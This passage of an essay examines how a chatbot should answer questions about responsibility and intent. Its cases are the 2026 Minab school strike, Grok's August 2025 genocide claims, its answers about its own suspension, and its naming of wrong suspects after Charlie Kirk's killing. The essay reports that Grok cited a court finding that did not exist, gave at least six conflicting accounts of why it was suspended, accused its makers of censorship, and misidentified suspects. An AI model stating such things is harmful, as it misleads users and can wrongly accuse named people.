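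0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

The numbers are invented, but they show how strongly such a video can favor one answer. The video doesn't change the odds on the question of intent, because the same missile would appear in it whether or not the planners had made a mistake.

The pattern of damage also counts against a misfire, because one stray missile could not have caused it. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent Guard compound.

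American officials have come close to confirming that the US was responsible but have not accepted responsibility. A preliminary US assessment in March concluded that the US was "likely" responsible, a person briefed on it told CBS News. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, Lotz reports. President Trump at first blamed Iran without evidence, then said he would accept the inquiry's results, according to Reuters (2026). In late June he was still saying, "I don't think it was us."

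On 17 September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe US forces had hit the school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt", and US officials did not answer the mission's request for information. Still, the missile, the damage, the leaked assessment and Cooper's testimony all support the mission's conclusion.

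### What the planners knew and meant to do

On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the US "would not deliberately target a school" and that the Pentagon would be investigating "if that was our strike" (Reuters, *US says it wouldn't deliberately target a school*, 2026). He left open whether the US had carried out the strike, so a bot that summarized his remarks as "the US denies bombing the school" would have been wrong. His statement was also weak evidence about intent, since a government's general policy can't establish what the people who planned one strike knew.

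The preliminary assessment suggested that the military may have relied on old intelligence that still had the area as part of a base. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The building belonged to the Guard base next door until it was fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade ago. An American official told AP that one analyst had apparently identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike. That information did not reach the people who develop targets.

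Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, said its staff had been updating the military's no-strike list until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds late satellite images and too much trust in AI to the causes the Pentagon's internal inquiry found.

Whether "the US knew" depends on who in the government is meant. If one analyst's finding is enough, parts of the government had known for years, but AP's source says the people who chose the target did not know. That account is weaker than the evidence about the missile because the source was anonymous and a mistake is less damaging to the military than a deliberate attack.

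The UN mission called the failure to update the target database and confirm the building's use before the strike more than mere negligence, as quoted in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). It concluded that the US had struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is recklessness, which lies between carelessness and intent: a planner recognizes the danger and goes ahead anyway. The finding is open to argument on whether an organization that holds a piece of information, or knows its lists are out of date, is "aware" of a risk that its planners may never have considered.

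The word "deliberate" adds to the confusion. Al Jazeera judged the targeting of the school "likely deliberate", which could mean either that someone aimed at the building or that they did so knowing, or because, it was a school. Amnesty's evidence of guided weapons supports the first meaning, but the public evidence falls well short of showing the second. A bot that answered "yes, it was deliberate" could be right in the first sense, but most readers would understand the second.

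| Wording | What it claims | Evidence on Minab |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit a school | Who acted, and the result | Strong |
| The US aimed at the building | The weapon went where someone sent it | Strong |
| The US hit the school by mistake | The planners did not know what it was | Leaks and anonymous sources |
| The US acted recklessly | It knew of a serious risk and went ahead | The UN mission's conclusion |
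| The US meant to kill schoolchildren | It knew, and wanted this result | Iran's accusation, with nothing public from the planning to support it |

The strike could be a war crime even if the claim in the last row is false. Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In March, Amnesty International (2026) argued that the strike might be a reckless, indiscriminate attack, described it as a war crime only conditionally, and called for a war crimes investigation. The UN mission later called it a war crime without that condition. The strike could therefore be a war crime even if Trump was right when he said in June that "nobody did that on purpose."

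### A reply on the first day and a reply now

On the afternoon of 28 February, a sound answer to the post about a deliberate attack would have been short:

> Videos show a badly damaged school in Minab. Iran blames the US and Israel, which are both striking the country today. Neither has confirmed hitting the school. Nothing public yet shows who fired, or whether anyone knew it was a school.

Every sentence in it would still accurately describe that day. It separates the strike, which people could already verify, from the accusation, which they could not. It also mentions that both countries were attacking Iran, because the accusation would otherwise seem to have no basis.

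By December 2026 the bot could answer much more firmly:

> The US very probably hit the school. Missile evidence and a UN inquiry point to American forces. According to leaks from the Pentagon's investigation, the cause was outdated target data. The UN inquiry called the strike reckless and a war crime. No public evidence shows a plan to kill children.

This reply states a conclusion about who was responsible and attributes the legal label to the body that applied it. The last sentence is the most likely to anger the person who asked, but without it a reader could take "war crime" to mean that the killing was intentional.

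### The genocide answers of August 2025

Claims of genocide are the hardest to settle in a short reply because the definition of genocide includes intent. On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. After the account returned, Grok told users it had been suspended for stating that Israel and the US "are committing genocide in Gaza".

In screenshots that Gizmodo (2025) could not verify, Grok wrote that the claim was "substantiated" by findings of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), UN experts, Amnesty and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem. *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) quotes a milder reply from the same day, which mentioned ICJ and UN reports on "plausible genocide" by Israel and on American complicity through arms. When a user asked whether it stood by its statement, Grok replied that it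 did and added, "Counterarguments deny intent, but facts substantiate the claim."

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts, including killing members of a group and deliberately imposing living conditions that will physically destroy it. These acts are genocide only if the people responsible intend to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", which lawyers call special intent. An army that bombs a street to kill fighters, knowing that many civilians will die, may be committing a war crime, but it is not committing genocide unless it also aims to destroy the group the civilians belong to.

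Governments seldom put genocidal intent in writing, so courts often have to infer it from governments' actions. The International Court of Justice sets a high standard for this. In its 2015 ruling on Croatia's case against Serbia, it required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable conclusion from the pattern of conduct.

The ICJ, which hears disputes between states, has not decided whether Israel meets that standard. South Africa brought the case in December 2023. In January 2024 the court found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible, and ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts. It issued further orders in March and May. All three orders are provisional measures, which protect people while a case is pending. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time of the first order, later told the BBC that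 the court had not found the claim of genocide itself plausible. Israel's written defense was not due until January 2026, so a final judgment is unlikely before 2027.

Amnesty found in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, and B'Tselem did so in July 2025. Human Rights Watch found acts of genocide but was more cautious about intent. On 16 September 2025, five weeks after Grok's suspension, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts of genocide and that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. The commission reports to the UN Human Rights Council, but it is not a court and does not speak for the UN as a whole.

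Israel called the commission's report distorted and false. It says that it is fighting Hamas in self-defense after the attack of 7 October 2023, that civilians die because Hamas operates among them, and that an army trying to destroy a people would not warn them of attacks or let in aid. Those who allege genocide point to the restrictions on food and medicine, the scale of the destruction and statements by senior Israeli officials. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a war against Hamas could reasonably explain the same conduct. If it could, the test the ICJ applied in 2015 is not met.

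On this record, several serious organizations had reached the conclusion that Grok stated about Israel, and Israel disputed it. Grok could have reported it that way. It was wrong to cite ICJ findings as proof, because the court had made no finding of genocide. The phrase "plausible genocide" was closer to the court's language but repeated the misreading that Donoghue had corrected.

The claim about the US had much less support. None of the bodies that Grok named had found that the US was itself committing genocide. In the screenshots, Grok said only that American complicity was "widely alleged". Complicity is a separate offense under the Genocide Convention, and an allegation of it can't support a claim that the US is committing genocide.

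Grok's remark about counterarguments was partly right, since facts can establish intent when no other explanation for them is reasonable. But the remark presented the denial of intent as a side issue. If Israel's account of its intent is true, then by definition it is not committing genocide, however many people it has killed.

A sound reply in August 2025 could have been:

Amnesty and the Israeli group B'Tselem have concluded that Israel is committing genocide in Gaza. Israel denies it and says its target is Hamas. The International Court of Justice has ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts but has not ruled on whether it committed any. Neither the two groups nor the court has found that the US is committing genocide.

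From 16 September, the reply should also have included the UN commission's conclusion, which supported the accusation more strongly than anything Grok had cited in August. Grok's earlier confident wording was still wrong, because it relied on a court ruling that did not exist.

### Grok on the reasons for its own suspension

The same episode also raised a smaller question about why X had suspended the account. Grok gave at least six answers. Some replies attributed the suspension to the genocide statement and added that "pro-Israel users" had reported it. Others attributed it to antisemitic responses or "inappropriate posts". In French, Grok cited statistics about homicide and race, and in Portuguese it suggested bugs or mass reporting. It also told some users that it had not been suspended.

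AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok wrote "Musk and xAI are censoring me" and suggested that one motive was to avoid driving away advertisers. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

Musk was probably right about that. Unless X gives Grok its moderation records, Grok has no more information about a suspension than any user does, and its many incompatible answers are what one would expect from guessing. A censorship motive is still possible, since X gave no official explanation and "a dumb error" doesn't identify who made the error or what it was. But Grok's accusation is not evidence of that motive.

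The chatbot could have answered "I don't know," which would have been correct. People in the thread had more reason than usual to believe a different answer, because the chatbot appeared to be describing something that had happened to it.

### A motive for the killing of Charlie Kirk

People also argue over the motives for killings in their own country, often before anyone knows who the killer is. After a gunman shot Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025, people on the left and the right each tried to link the gunman to the other side. Journalists at CBS identified ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person as the suspect before the authorities released a name. After the authorities announced an arrest, Grok told some users that the suspect was a registered Republican and others that he was a nonpartisan voter. Voter records showed no party affiliation.

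Even a correct answer about the 22-year-old's party registration would have been poor evidence of why he might have shot someone. Users who asked about it were really looking for a motive, and Grok's answer seemed to reveal one.

Until prosecutors filed charges on 16 September, the right answer was that nobody had established a motive, with a warning that names circulating on X might belong to innocent people. Prosecutors then presented better evidence, quoting messages in which the suspect, asked why he had done it, allegedly wrote that he had "had enough" of Kirk's "hatred". His mother had told investigators that he had moved to the left politically. From then on, a bot could have answered that prosecutors were alleging a political motive, quoted the message and noted that no court had yet tested the evidence.

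The Kirk case differs from Minab in the available evidence. One person's messages can reveal a motive within days, but the reasons for a military strike are scattered across target files that outsiders can't read. A rule that bots should never discuss intent would therefore be too strict.

### Reporting who says what, or reaching a conclusion

An operator could tell its chatbot to report only who attributes an act to whom. The best argument for this policy is that the bot can't inspect a target file or question a witness, and it performs worst on the breaking stories where accusations spread fastest. An attributed statement such as "Iran blamed the US and Israel on 28 February" also remains accurate whatever investigators find later. If Grok reached its own conclusions, one company under Musk's control would be issuing verdicts on genocide to everyone who asks. The Hamburg court's order over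 Campact also gives xAI a legal reason for restraint, because the court held the company responsible for a claim that Grok had presented as fact.

But strict attribution lets a government keep a question open by refusing to answer it. AP notes that the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to members of Congress, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the Minab report in April 2026 and the command then held on to it. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would be published after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre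 of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan.

A bot that could say only "Iran blames the US, and Trump doubts it" would have given nearly the same answer in October as in March, although the evidence had changed completely. The reply would contain no false statement but would mislead readers by presenting a well-supported finding and an unsupported doubt as equally credible. Attribution doesn't remove the operator's influence either, since someone has to choose which sources to quote and in what order.

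The case for drawing a conclusion is strongest when independent kinds of evidence agree. The missile identification, the pattern of damage and testimony from the accused military come close to meeting that test. A bot that still gave no conclusion in December 2026 about who hit the school would leave out the most useful thing it could tell a reader.

The two policies suit different questions. Outsiders can often obtain physical evidence of what happened and who did it, so the bot should state a conclusion once that evidence is strong, with a word such as "probably" where needed. Evidence of what the actors knew and intended is usually in records they control, so the bot should normally report who has drawn which conclusion and by what standard. It should state its own conclusion about knowledge or intent only when the actor has openly declared an aim or a court has decided the matter. The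 bot should treat legal labels the same way, since a court, a UN commission and a campaign group can all use the word "genocide" after very different procedures.

A bot that attributes every claim about intent to its source will sound evasive when the accusation is correct, and victims may reasonably resent it. But a confident false accusation against a named person seems more harmful in a public thread, where it can spread within minutes, as the misidentifications after Kirk's death did.

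An operator has to apply whatever rule it chooses to both sides, and an auditor could use the UN report on Iran to test whether it does. In it, the mission found that the US had committed war crimes and that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity when they crushed protests. The auditor could tag Grok under posts about each finding and compare the wording of its replies. If Grok stated one finding as fact and called the other an allegation, the difference could not come from the source.
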